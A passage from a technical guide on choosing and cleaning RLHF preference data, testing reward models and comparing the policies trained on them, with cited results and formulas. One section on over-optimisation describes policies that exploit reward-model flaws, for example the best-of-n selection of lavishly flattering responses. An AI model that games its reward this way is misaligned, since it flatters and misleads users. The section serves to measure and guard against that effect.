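The filter, as Lin and colleagues define it, is a poor way to find mistaken labels because it uses the size of the gap regardless of which response the annotator preferred. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on an obvious pair, the gap is still large and the mistaken label stays in the dataset.

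### Correcting labels with other models

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used a committee of eight existing reward models to look for mistakes in HH-RLHF. All eight disagreed with the human label on 7% of pairs, and five to seven disagreed with it on another 19%. Three people then examined 160 of the pairs, 40 from each of four levels of committee support for the human label, and explained their choices.

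When the whole committee and at least two of the three people disagreed with the original label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of the cases to mislabelling. Mislabelling explained only 2% of the cases in which the three people disagreed with one another. Most of those disagreements came from different thresholds for what counts as a good response (37%), different criteria (29%) or questions that depend on taste (28%).

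Yeh and colleagues therefore reversed the 7% of labels that all eight models opposed. They also removed pairs about harmlessness when only one to three models supported the label, because both responses were often bad. These made up about 8% of all pairs. They kept everything else. They then used DPO to train one Llama-3-8B model on the cleaned data and another on the original data. GPT-4o judged the model trained on cleaned data to be better or equal on 77 of 100 prompts.

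They also compared simpler ways of cleaning, using a ninth reward model to score the trained policies' responses.

| Treatment of the original labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| No cleaning | 5.30 |
| Remove labels that all eight models opposed | 5.49 |
| Reverse labels that all eight opposed | 6.00 |
| Remove labels that at least five opposed | 7.14 |
| Treat labels according to the likely cause | 7.32 |
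| Reverse labels that at least five opposed | 7.40 |

Reversing every label that at least five models opposed scored slightly higher than the more careful method of sorting labels by cause, so the experiment does not show that sorting produces a better policy. The experiment is also biased towards following the committee of models rather than the annotators, because another reward model gave the scores.

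Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 choose between the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair four times. They kept a pair if GPT-4 chose the same response at least three times, even if the annotator had preferred the other. They removed pairs for which GPT-4 chose each response twice, along with toxic preferred responses, empty responses and duplicates.

Of 76,256 training pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the annotator on 51,714 and disagreed on 20,938. The researchers removed only 3,604 pairs (5%), including 2,368 even splits. Any gain from this cleaning therefore probably comes mostly from relabelling and is weak evidence about whether to discard close pairs.

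DPO training on the cleaned data raised the average score of responses from −10.1 to −9.4 for Pythia-2.8B and from −9.3 to −9.0 for LLaMA-7B. The scores come from a reward model, Starling-34B, and have no natural unit, so it is hard to say how much better a user would find the responses.

GPT-4's preferences may have influenced both the cleaning and the evaluation in these two studies. At least six of the eight models on the committee were trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and GPT-4o then judged the policies. Starling-34B was also trained on labels from GPT-4. Some of the improvement may therefore be closer agreement with GPT-4, and neither study had people compare policies trained on the cleaned data with policies trained on the original data. Still, Yeh and colleagues' annotators found many plain mistakes, which suggests that at least some of the corrections were sound.

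### Training on every vote

A developer can also keep the divided pairs and train on all the votes. If a share q of annotators prefers response A, and the reward model predicts that preference with probability P, the loss is

−q × log P − (1 − q) × log(1 − P)

This loss is lowest when P, the predicted probability that one response is preferred, equals q, the share of annotators who preferred it. With a vote of 3 to 1, training stops pushing the two scores apart at P = 75%. If the developer used only the majority label, training would keep widening the gap. Tied pairs also contribute to training, because a vote of 2 to 2 pulls the scores together.

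Treating each vote as a separate training example gives the same result, except that pairs with more votes get more weight. The method does not need an accurate vote share for every pair, because random variation averages out across many similar pairs even if each has only one label. Getting an accurate share for every pair would be expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating an even split to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 97 labels.

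Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B reward models on MultiPref, using either majority labels or every annotator's vote. The model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 79% on pairs where annotators agreed and 66% on pairs that most called a tie. Training on every vote lowered these figures to 67% and 58% but, as described earlier, made the model no better at separating pairs that divided annotators from pairs on which they agreed.

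The models that predict a spread as well as an average score did better. The experiments tested reward models and AI judges, so they don't establish that training on every vote produces a better policy. Still, the method keeps information that a majority label discards, and it adds no labelling cost if the developer already has the votes.

### A rule for separating mistakes from difficult pairs

The most defensible rule is to treat a label as a probable mistake only when independent judges consistently disagree with it, and to treat a pair as difficult when the judges also disagree with each other. The judges can be people, reward models or both, but they should not all have learned from the same labels.

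| Human labels | Several reward models or AI judges | Probable explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, or one dissenting vote | Nearly all oppose it | Mistake | Have another person check it, then correct it if necessary |
| Several people agree | Nearly all oppose them | Bias shared by the people or by the models | Ask an expert before changing the label |
| People are divided | Also divided | Close pair or difference in taste | Keep all the votes, or give the pair less weight |
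| People say both responses are bad | Any result | No useful preference | Remove the pair |

Yeh and colleagues recommend a similar check, in which annotators look again at pairs where every reward model scores the rejected response higher. If these made up 7% of a 10,000-pair dataset, as they do in HH-RLHF, the check would require about 700 extra labels and cost $700 to $7,000 at Lambert's prices. The researchers also recommend letting annotators mark both responses as bad instead of inventing a preference.

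The developer should not reverse labels on close pairs just because a model slightly prefers the other response. Wu's experiment, described earlier, showed how much damage systematic errors on these pairs can do. But a dataset made up mostly of evenly split pairs, like Gooding and Mansoor's lowest-agreement set, is also a poor choice.

Before discarding difficult pairs, a developer can train one reward model on the filtered data and another on a random sample of the same size. The developer needs to test both on the same unfiltered test set, preferably one with several human labels per pair. Yeh and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 72% with the original data to 83% with the cleaned data, but they tested each model on its own version of the test set, and the cleaned version may have been easier.

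## Testing the reward model, and what the result says about the policy

After deciding which pairs and labels to keep, the developer can train a reward model and measure its accuracy on held-out pairs. With a carefully built test set, this accuracy is a fair way to compare two reward models, but it is a much weaker guide to how good the policy will be.

### Building the test set

The developer should split the data by prompt, not by pair. If each prompt has five pairs and the developer sets aside a random tenth of all pairs, almost every test pair shares its prompt, and perhaps one of its responses, with a training pair. The reward model can then score well on the test just by memorizing which responses won.

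Prompts can also leak in from public datasets. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a public test of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from previously unpublished chatbot conversations. They also checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common benchmarks.

Some annotators should label only test pairs. On a team of twenty, the developer might keep four annotators out of the training data, then have both groups label the same test pairs. A reward model that scores 78% on the training group's labels and 70% on the held-out group's labels has probably learned some of the training group's habits. The held-out annotators may also just be less careful, so the developer needs each group's error rate before drawing that conclusion.

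Each test pair should have independent labels from several people. An experiment by Wu suggests that asking annotators to review their own choices is a poor substitute. Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and many justified a choice they had not made.

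The test responses should come from several models. Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, so a test that used only one model's responses would favour reward models from the same family.

### The ceiling that label errors set

Let a be the share of pairs on which the reward model is truly right, and e the share of test labels that are wrong. With only two options, the model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated,

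measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 16% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect reward model scores only 84%. The table shows how a majority vote among several annotators raises this maximum.

| True accuracy | One label per pair | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| 90% | 77% | 85% | 87% |
| 80% | 70% | 76% | 78% |
| 70% | 64% | 67% | 69% |

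Rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy as (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e), where e is the share of votes that are mistakes. The result depends heavily on e. The best reward model that Frick and colleagues tested agreed with 66.6% of 16,038 votes from LMArena. Its true accuracy was 74% if 16% of the votes were mistakes, and 82% if 24% were.

The error rate of some datasets is uncertain. The 24% error rate estimated earlier for HH-RLHF puts the ceiling at 76%, but participants in Wu's experiment agreed with the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. If both sets of labels were equally noisy, the error rate would be about 33% and the ceiling 67%. A reward model that scores 67% on this dataset could therefore be mediocre or nearly perfect, depending on which estimate is right.

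Differences in taste put the same ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy. If 84% of people prefer one response in every pair, a reward model that always picks the popular response agrees with 84% of single votes. Collecting more votes per pair and comparing the model with the majority raises the score, but the score then measures only agreement with the majority.

### When the test shares the annotators' bias

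The formula fails if the reward model has learned the annotators' mistakes. Suppose the annotators wrongly choose the longer response on 16% of pairs and make no other errors. A reward model that learns to make the same errors scores 100% against their labels but is right on only 84% of pairs, while a reward model that is always right scores 84%. The test ranks the worse model higher, and collecting more labels from the same annotators will not fix this.

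OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people who labelled its training data, because training encourages the model to exploit quirks of the labelling. New annotators help only if they do not share the first group's bias.

An easy check is to test a rule that always picks the longer response. Frick and colleagues tested this rule on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. It picked the correct answer in 46% of pairs overall and 31% of programming pairs. If the rule scores 65% on a buyer's own test and the reward model scores 70%, much of the reward model's accuracy may come from length.

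### How many pairs the test needs

Two reward models should take the test on the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they disagree can separate them. Suppose they disagree on 10% of pairs, and the first is right on 6% and the second on 4%. The first is then 2 points more accurate. To detect a difference of d four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs approximately

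n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − d²) / d²

pairs, where D is the share on which the models disagree. With D = 0.10 and d = 0.02, this is 7.84 × 0.0996 / 0.0004, or about 1,950 pairs. If the models disagreed on 30% of pairs, the developer would need about 5,900. Testing each model on a separate set would take about 8,200 pairs per set, assuming accuracy near 70%.

Label errors make a difference between two models harder to detect. At a 16% error rate, a true gap of 2 points is measured as 1.36, and the number of pairs needed to detect it rises to about 4,200. Taking the majority of three labels per pair reduces this to 2,600 pairs but requires 7,900 labels in total. Single labels are therefore cheaper for comparing two models, unless pairs are expensive to prepare. The developer can collect repeated labels on a smaller sample to estimate the ceiling.

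This calculation compares two particular reward models, not the datasets behind them. Training twice on the same data produces two slightly different models, so a buyer comparing datasets should train several models on each one. Wu could always detect the effect of flipping 20% of the training labels by comparing one pair of models, but needed several training runs to detect the effect of flipping 10%.

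### From accuracy to the policy in a simulation

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the policy's performance. They trained ten reward models on the same data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. They then used each model in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations.

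For each combination, the researchers measured the copy's accuracy on prompts from RewardBench, the older public test. They then used the copy to improve an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, through either best-of-n or PPO, and compared the result with that of using the gold model. For example, if the gold model scores the starting policy at 1.0, the policy trained on the gold model at 3.0, and the policy trained on the copy at 2.5, the copy delivered 75% of the possible gain.

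The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. (A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.) But reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies. Under PPO, picking the most accurate copy was roughly as good as always getting the second-best result out of nine.

Under best-of-n, reward model accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the policy's gain in mathematics, while accuracy on chat, programming or safety prompts correlated with that gain at only 0.24 to 0.34. Accuracy also became steadily worse at predicting the PPO results as the researchers replaced more of the test prompts with reworded or new ones. A buyer who wants a better medical assistant should therefore test the reward model on medical prompts.

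Ranking five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Much of that advantage disappeared when both designs had the same labelling budget. Calibration error was a very weak predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that flipped labels can improve calibration.

These correlations probably overstate how useful accuracy is, because the ten reward models differed only in how many of their labels were flipped at random, a kind of fault that accuracy measures well. Real datasets also differ in their biases.

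### Over-optimisation

A policy over-optimises a reward model when its score from that model keeps rising while its real quality stalls or falls. Aouad and colleagues recount that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern with a gold reward model. The gold score first rose with the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, then declined.

A reward model can have high accuracy and still contain the flaw that makes the policy bad. Suppose, for example, that 1 response in 100 is bad because it contains lavish flattery, but the reward model gives it the top score and ranks all other responses correctly. Only 2% of random pairs contain a flattering response, so accuracy is still about 98%. But a best-of-64 sample contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ = 47%, and the reward model will rank it first. With 256 responses, the probability is 92%.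 PPO has the same effect because it makes high-scoring responses more common.

Random errors are less dangerous. Wen and colleagues consider a reward model whose score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. In this case, the reward model's accuracy determines how much of any gain in score reflects higher true quality.

| Accuracy | Share of the score gain that is real |
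|---|---|
| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

Quality then rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. Wen and colleagues' experiments did not always follow this pattern. With one reward model as the gold standard, the gold score hardly dropped as n increased in best-of-n sampling. With another, it declined for nearly every copy, although these copies were about as accurate as those of the first model.

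The theory by Aouad and colleagues also gives a rough limit on how far a policy can safely move with a given amount of data. The gain in true quality is at most about

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where σ is the spread of quality among responses, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses in the data that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving further adds risk without adding quality. If p is 1%, 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 4.6, equivalent to choosing the best of 270 responses. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is about 8, or the best of 8,100. The value of p is invented and the theory is simplified, so these numbers only illustrate how the limit grows.

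### Nine policies judged by people

In the last step of their experiment, Frick and colleagues used human votes instead of simulated preferences. People cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model had written which response. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and all nine reward models scored these same responses. Frick and colleagues then built a separate set of DPO pairs from each reward model's scores, with the top-scoring response as the preferred one and a randomly chosen lower-ranked response as the rejected one.

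The table shows each reward model's accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in mathematics, science, programming and similar tasks, followed by the score voters gave its policy. The starting model scored 1178.

| Reward model | Accuracy on correct answers | Policy's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
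| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

Four of the nine policies scored no better than the model they started from. The best policy led the starting model by 38 points, which means voters would prefer it only about 55% of the time. Larger reward models were not reliably better. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy, and InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter version did better than its 20-billion-parameter one.

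Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on the 16,038 human votes predicted the policies' scores best, with an overall correlation of 0.77. Using a reward model's weakest categories instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a policy in training can exploit any weak spot. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' scores, but the researchers had picked popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, so those scores varied little.

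Nine points are too few to establish much, though. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also compared seven measures in seven prompt categories on the human votes alone. Even if none of those 49 combinations were really related to the policies, two or three would look statistically significant by chance. Removing a single reward model, Athene-RM-70B, also lowers the correlation in the table between accuracy and the policy's score from 0.60 to 0.33.

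Another weakness is that the test labels and the final votes came from the same website, so a taste that its visitors share would raise both a reward model's accuracy on the labels and its policy's score in the votes. When the researchers adjusted the policies' scores for response style, accuracy on human votes predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on correct answers predicted them as well as before. They caution that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

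### Where higher scores stop helping

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than RewardBench. The reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original test. Another section checks whether the model treats equally good answers alike, such as "red" and "green" when the user asks for a colour of the rainbow.

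RewardBench 2 tested whether its scores predict how well a reward model picks good responses. Each of 113 reward models chose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven benchmarks, and the correlation between a model's score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. That is high, but the models ranged from very poor to excellent, and a wide range makes a strong correlation easier to obtain. The responses came from a fairly weak model, because stronger models got so many questions right that the choice hardly mattered.

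PPO gave a different result. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train a policy called Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training. The table shows some of the runs.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family as the policy | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Same family | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Same family | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
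| Same family, trained on flipped labels | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Same family, trained on flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Same family, different training prompts | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

Policies trained with the nine suitable reward models all levelled off at about 60, although the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. The best policy came from a reward model near the bottom of that range. Below that range, the RewardBench 2 score helped predict policy performance, and training with the worst reward model ruined the policy.

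Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest RewardBench 2 score was also the best at choosing among 16 responses, yet it improved the policy by less than half a point. It was built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of a Tulu model. The two share a pretrained model and differ only in later training, so even a modest mismatch with the policy seems to matter. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those used for PPO also did worse. Malik and colleagues saw the same pattern with four other tests for reward models. They advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished model.

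A buyer comparing two datasets should therefore train both reward models from the same starting point as the policy. If they then score 55 and 68, the higher score alone does not justify a higher price. The plateau may be partly due to the nine benchmarks, which include mathematics and factual knowledge and could miss differences that users would notice. But *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result in a very different field, simulated control. Reward models for 12 tasks differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the policies trained on them performed about equally well.

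### Equally accurate reward models that teach at different speeds

These links may be weak because accuracy measures only the order of the scores, while training also depends on the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect.

Suppose a policy answers a prompt in one of three ways. Response A is clear, B is correct but rambling, and C is gibberish. The policy writes A and B equally often and almost never writes C. Two reward models score the responses as follows.

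| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second reward model | 1 | 0.98 | −1 |

Both reward models rank every pair correctly, so both have 100% accuracy. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the push towards a response equals its probability times the difference between its score and the policy's average score. Response A has a probability of 0.5 and a score of 1 under both models. With the first model, the average score is 0.5, so the push towards A is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. With the second, the average is 0.99, so the push is 0.5 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.005. Because this push is 50 times smaller, learning to prefer A takes 50 times as long with the second model.

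The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model makes this worse. With a penalty strength τ of 0.1, the ideal policy under the first reward model writes A almost every time. Under the second, the odds of A over B are e^(0.02/0.1) = 1.22, so even unlimited training would raise A's share only from 50% to 55%.

The second reward model's scores already cover the same range as the first's, but nearly all of that range lies between gibberish and everything else. Multiplying all the scores by a constant therefore does not make the two models equivalent. Some training algorithms, including the widely used GRPO, divide the scores by their spread on each prompt. That would restore the push in this example, but with a real reward model it would also magnify random errors in the tiny gap between A and B.

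Razin and colleagues measure the gaps by the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses, which is 0.25 for the first reward model here and 0.0001 for the second. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer.

They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with another reward model as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs, some written by the policy and some by other models. A sixth ranked responses exactly as the gold model did, but with smaller gaps between their scores.

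| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold score, while accuracy had a negative correlation. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is no surprise and should not be taken as a general rule, because there were only six reward models and one was designed to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. Accuracy mattered more as training went on. Razin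 and colleagues found that policies trained on imperfect reward models levelled off sooner than one trained on the gold model, and sometimes got worse.

The table also shows that a reward model's test accuracy depends on which model wrote the test responses. A reward model trained only on other models' responses was 76% accurate on similar pairs, but only 59% accurate on the policy's responses, which it would have to score during training. Such reward models trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation. Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from including the policy's own responses in the test. The two results are compatible, since random label flips make a reward model worse at judging all responses, while a gap in its training data affects only the kinds of responses it has not seen. A buyer rarely knows which fault a dataset has, so the test set should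 include some of the policy's own responses.

The best reward model also varies with the policy. When Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama families, no single reward model was best for all of them. Training with the highest-variance reward model always produced the largest gain in that model's own score, but the model was inaccurate, so the gold score did not rise to match.

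### Attempts to find a better predictor

Some ranking errors do no harm, and a few help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same push formula to show why. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a correct score of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a correct score of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all other answers have a correct score of −1. If the reward model gives the correct scores, the push towards the mediocre answer is 26 times as strong as the push towards the best one, and the policy can get stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves straight towards the best answer.

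Errors among low-scoring responses are usually harmless too. If a reward model gives the better of two responses 1.0 and the worse one 1.5, but the policy's average score is 2.0, training makes both less likely. Shang and colleagues therefore propose a "harm-aware" accuracy, which ignores a wrong ranking when the worse response scores below the policy's average.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They conclude that adjusting accuracy may not be enough.

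*R-Align* (2026) reports a more promising result for reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. Accuracy on the choices alone only weakly predicted the trained policies' performance. On HelpSteer3, a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with that performance. To use this method, a buyer would need trustworthy reasons to compare against, which most preference datasets do not contain.

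Specialised tests do not clearly solve the problem either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measures how well reward models adapt to individual users. Its rank correlation with policy results was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two other personalised tests. These values are all multiples of 1/35, which is consistent with ranking six reward models. If so, none of the correlations is statistically significant, because with six models the threshold is about 0.89.

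*PRMB* (2026), a test for counselling conversations, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The first correlation is statistically significant and the second falls just short, which the paper treats as a sign that its test is more reliable. However, the reported significance levels correspond to nine reward models, far too few to distinguish 0.70 from 0.63.

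### A best-of-n check before training a policy

A buyer can look for over-optimisation without training a policy. The starting policy generates 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the reward model is used to select the highest-scoring response from the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. New annotators then compare each selected response with a random response to the same prompt. This takes 600 labels, or $600 to $6,000 at Lambert's prices. The buyer can also use the scores, at no extra cost, to check whether the reward model separates the policy's typical responses or gives them all nearly the same score.

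The picks should win more often as the number of responses grows. If they win 60% of comparisons at 4 responses, 68% at 16 and 55% at 64, the reward model is probably rewarding something people dislike. With 200 prompts, each win rate is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so the buyer should ignore small dips. Frick and colleagues plotted similar curves for up to 32 responses, using problems with checkable answers. On the programming problems, many reward models chose worse answers as the number of responses grew.

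This check can rule out a bad reward model, but passing it doesn't guarantee a good policy. The reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 responses, but PPO training with them produced worse policies than training with reward models that scored 20 points lower on RewardBench 2.

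## Comparing datasets by the policies trained on them

Tests of the reward model can rule out a bad dataset. To find out which of two reasonable datasets gives the better policy, a developer has to train a policy on each and compare the policies' responses.

### A fair comparison

If the aim is to compare annotators, both suppliers should label the same pairs. Otherwise one policy may perform better because of the prompts or responses in its dataset. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred responses, and much less on that of the rejected ones. A supplier whose responses come from a stronger model could therefore produce the better policy even with careless labels.

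The developer trains a policy on each set of labels, using the same starting model, training method and number of steps. Noisier labels may work best with different values of settings such as the learning rate and DPO's β, so tuning these on one supplier's data and reusing them for the other favours the first supplier. It is fairer to try, say, five combinations of settings for each dataset and pick the best on a separate set of prompts.

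Frick and colleagues kept even the random choices constant when they compared nine reward models. For each prompt, they used the same randomly drawn rank to pick the rejected response from every model's ranking, so a lucky draw could not favour one model.

The finished policies then answer prompts that appear in neither the training data nor the tuning set. Judges see each pair of answers in random order and compare them without knowing which policy wrote which. The judges should not work for either supplier, since a supplier's annotators would probably prefer the policy that learned their habits.

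### Two suppliers

In an invented example, suppliers A and B both charge $30 an hour. A's annotators agree on 78% of pairs (kappa 0.56) and produce 24 labels an hour, while B's agree on 69% (kappa 0.38) and produce 14. Labels per hour multiplied by kappa is 13.4 for A and 5.3 for B, so A is 2.5 times as productive by this measure.

Each supplier delivers 10,000 labelled pairs, with its own prompts and responses. Supplier A's dataset costs $12,500 and supplier B's costs about $21,400. The developer trains a policy on each dataset, and judges prefer the response from B's policy in 52.5% of comparisons.

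Because the datasets are the same size, this result compares the value of the suppliers' pairs without accounting for cost. That is the right comparison when suitable prompts are scarce, or when the developer wants to know whether a supplier's annotator training works. To decide which supplier to hire, the developer should match the datasets by money spent, including the cost of review and rejected labels. For $21,400, A could supply about 17,100 pairs, and a policy trained on them might match or beat the other supplier's. A single order of that size allows both comparisons if the developer trains one policy on all the pairs and another on a random 10,000.

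*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also assumes a fixed labelling budget and studies which pairs a developer should label to improve the final policy the most.

### How many judgments and training runs

Suppose B's policy really does win 52.5% of the time. To detect this four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.025² = 3,136

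judged comparisons. Here 0.25 is the variance of a single comparison and 0.025 is the distance from an even split. At Lambert's prices, about 3,100 human judgments would cost $3,100 to $31,000, which could be almost as much as the two datasets together. With only 500 comparisons, the 95% interval around 52.5% would run from 48% to 57%.

This calculation covers only these two policies, and training again on the same labels would give different ones. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, reports two runs of KTO, an alternative to DPO, with the same starting model, preference data and questions. They scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, and differed by 6.5 points on one group of 200 questions. Two runs of another method, SimPO, both scored 57.2%, so the size of the variation is hard to predict.

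Results can vary even more between runs of reinforcement learning. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two ways of rewarding a model, with three runs of each. On one measure of behaviour, the runs with the first reward scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. That spread is wider than the difference between the two rewards' averages, so a developer with one run of each could have concluded that either reward produced the higher score.

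If the win rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the average win rate is

√(s²/R + 0.25/N)

where R is the number of policies trained per supplier and N is the total number of comparisons. Suppose s is 2 points. With one policy per supplier and 3,136 comparisons, the standard error is 2.2 points, and the interval around 52.5% again runs from 48% to 57%. More judgments can't bring the standard error below 2 points. With ten policies per supplier, the developer would need about 6,300 comparisons to have the original chance of detecting the difference, and slightly more in practice because s is itself an estimate.

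Using the same random seeds for both datasets may remove some of this variation. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compared two training methods this way, with three seeds for each of two model sizes. Scores on six mathematics benchmarks varied by about half a point from seed to seed, but the new method led by 1.9 to 2.4 points in all six matched comparisons.

### Why the less consistent supplier might win

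If B's lead holds up, the developer still has to explain it. The table lists four possibilities to test.

| Explanation | Measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| B's pairs are harder | Each supplier labels 500 of the other's pairs, with two annotators per pair | Both teams agree on about 78% of A's pairs and 69% of B's |
| B's prompts are better | One model writes new responses to both sets of prompts, one team labels them all, and the developer trains a policy on each set | The policy trained on B's prompts still wins |
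| A's annotators share a bias | Experts label the pairs that both suppliers have labelled | A's annotators choose the longer response much more often than the experts do |
| Chance | New training runs and new test prompts | The lead disappears |

The first measurement would explain the gap in agreement, but not necessarily why B's policy is better. To find out why, the developer could have B's annotators relabel A's 10,000 pairs for about $21,400. If a policy trained on the new labels beats the one trained on A's labels, B's annotators are giving more useful labels. If not, B's advantage probably comes from its prompts or responses, and the developer could send those to A for labelling at the lower price.

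Published experiments don't settle whether harder pairs are better for training. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports that models trained on selected difficult pairs often matched models trained on the full dataset. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, got better policies by keeping the pairs with the largest score gaps.

The choice of prompts may matter too. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that models learned to separate good responses from bad ones more clearly when trained on prompts with high variance in preferences than when trained on a random half of the prompts. But its evaluations have standard errors of 1% to 2%, which are large compared with a lead of 2.5 points. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active and random selection of pairs over several seeds and finds that random selection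 is hard to outperform.

### What an average can hide

A win rate of 52.5% can be an average of very different results. If B's policy wins 55% of comparisons on English prompts, which make up 90% of the test, and only 30% on prompts in other languages, the average is 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 30 = 52.5%. With 3,100 comparisons, about 310 would be in other languages, enough to detect a loss this large. A topic that makes up 2% of the test would get only 62 comparisons, so the developer should add prompts for small groups that matter and report the results for those groups separately.

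In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained eight base models with DPO on each of five public datasets, using the same training settings. One dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, contains only programming tasks. The table shows by how many points training on it raised or lowered the scores of two base models.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (HumanEval) | +12.8 | +11.9 |
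| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | +9.3 | +0.5 |
| Science questions (ARC-C) | −9.9 | +0.3 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | −7.0 | +0.4 |
| Average of 14 tests | +0.1 | +1.6 |

Llama's average score hardly changed, although the model became much better at programming and much worse at science questions. Training on the same pairs gave Qwen a similar gain in programming without the loss in science. A developer that tested the dataset only on Qwen would therefore not expect the loss in science when using it on Llama.

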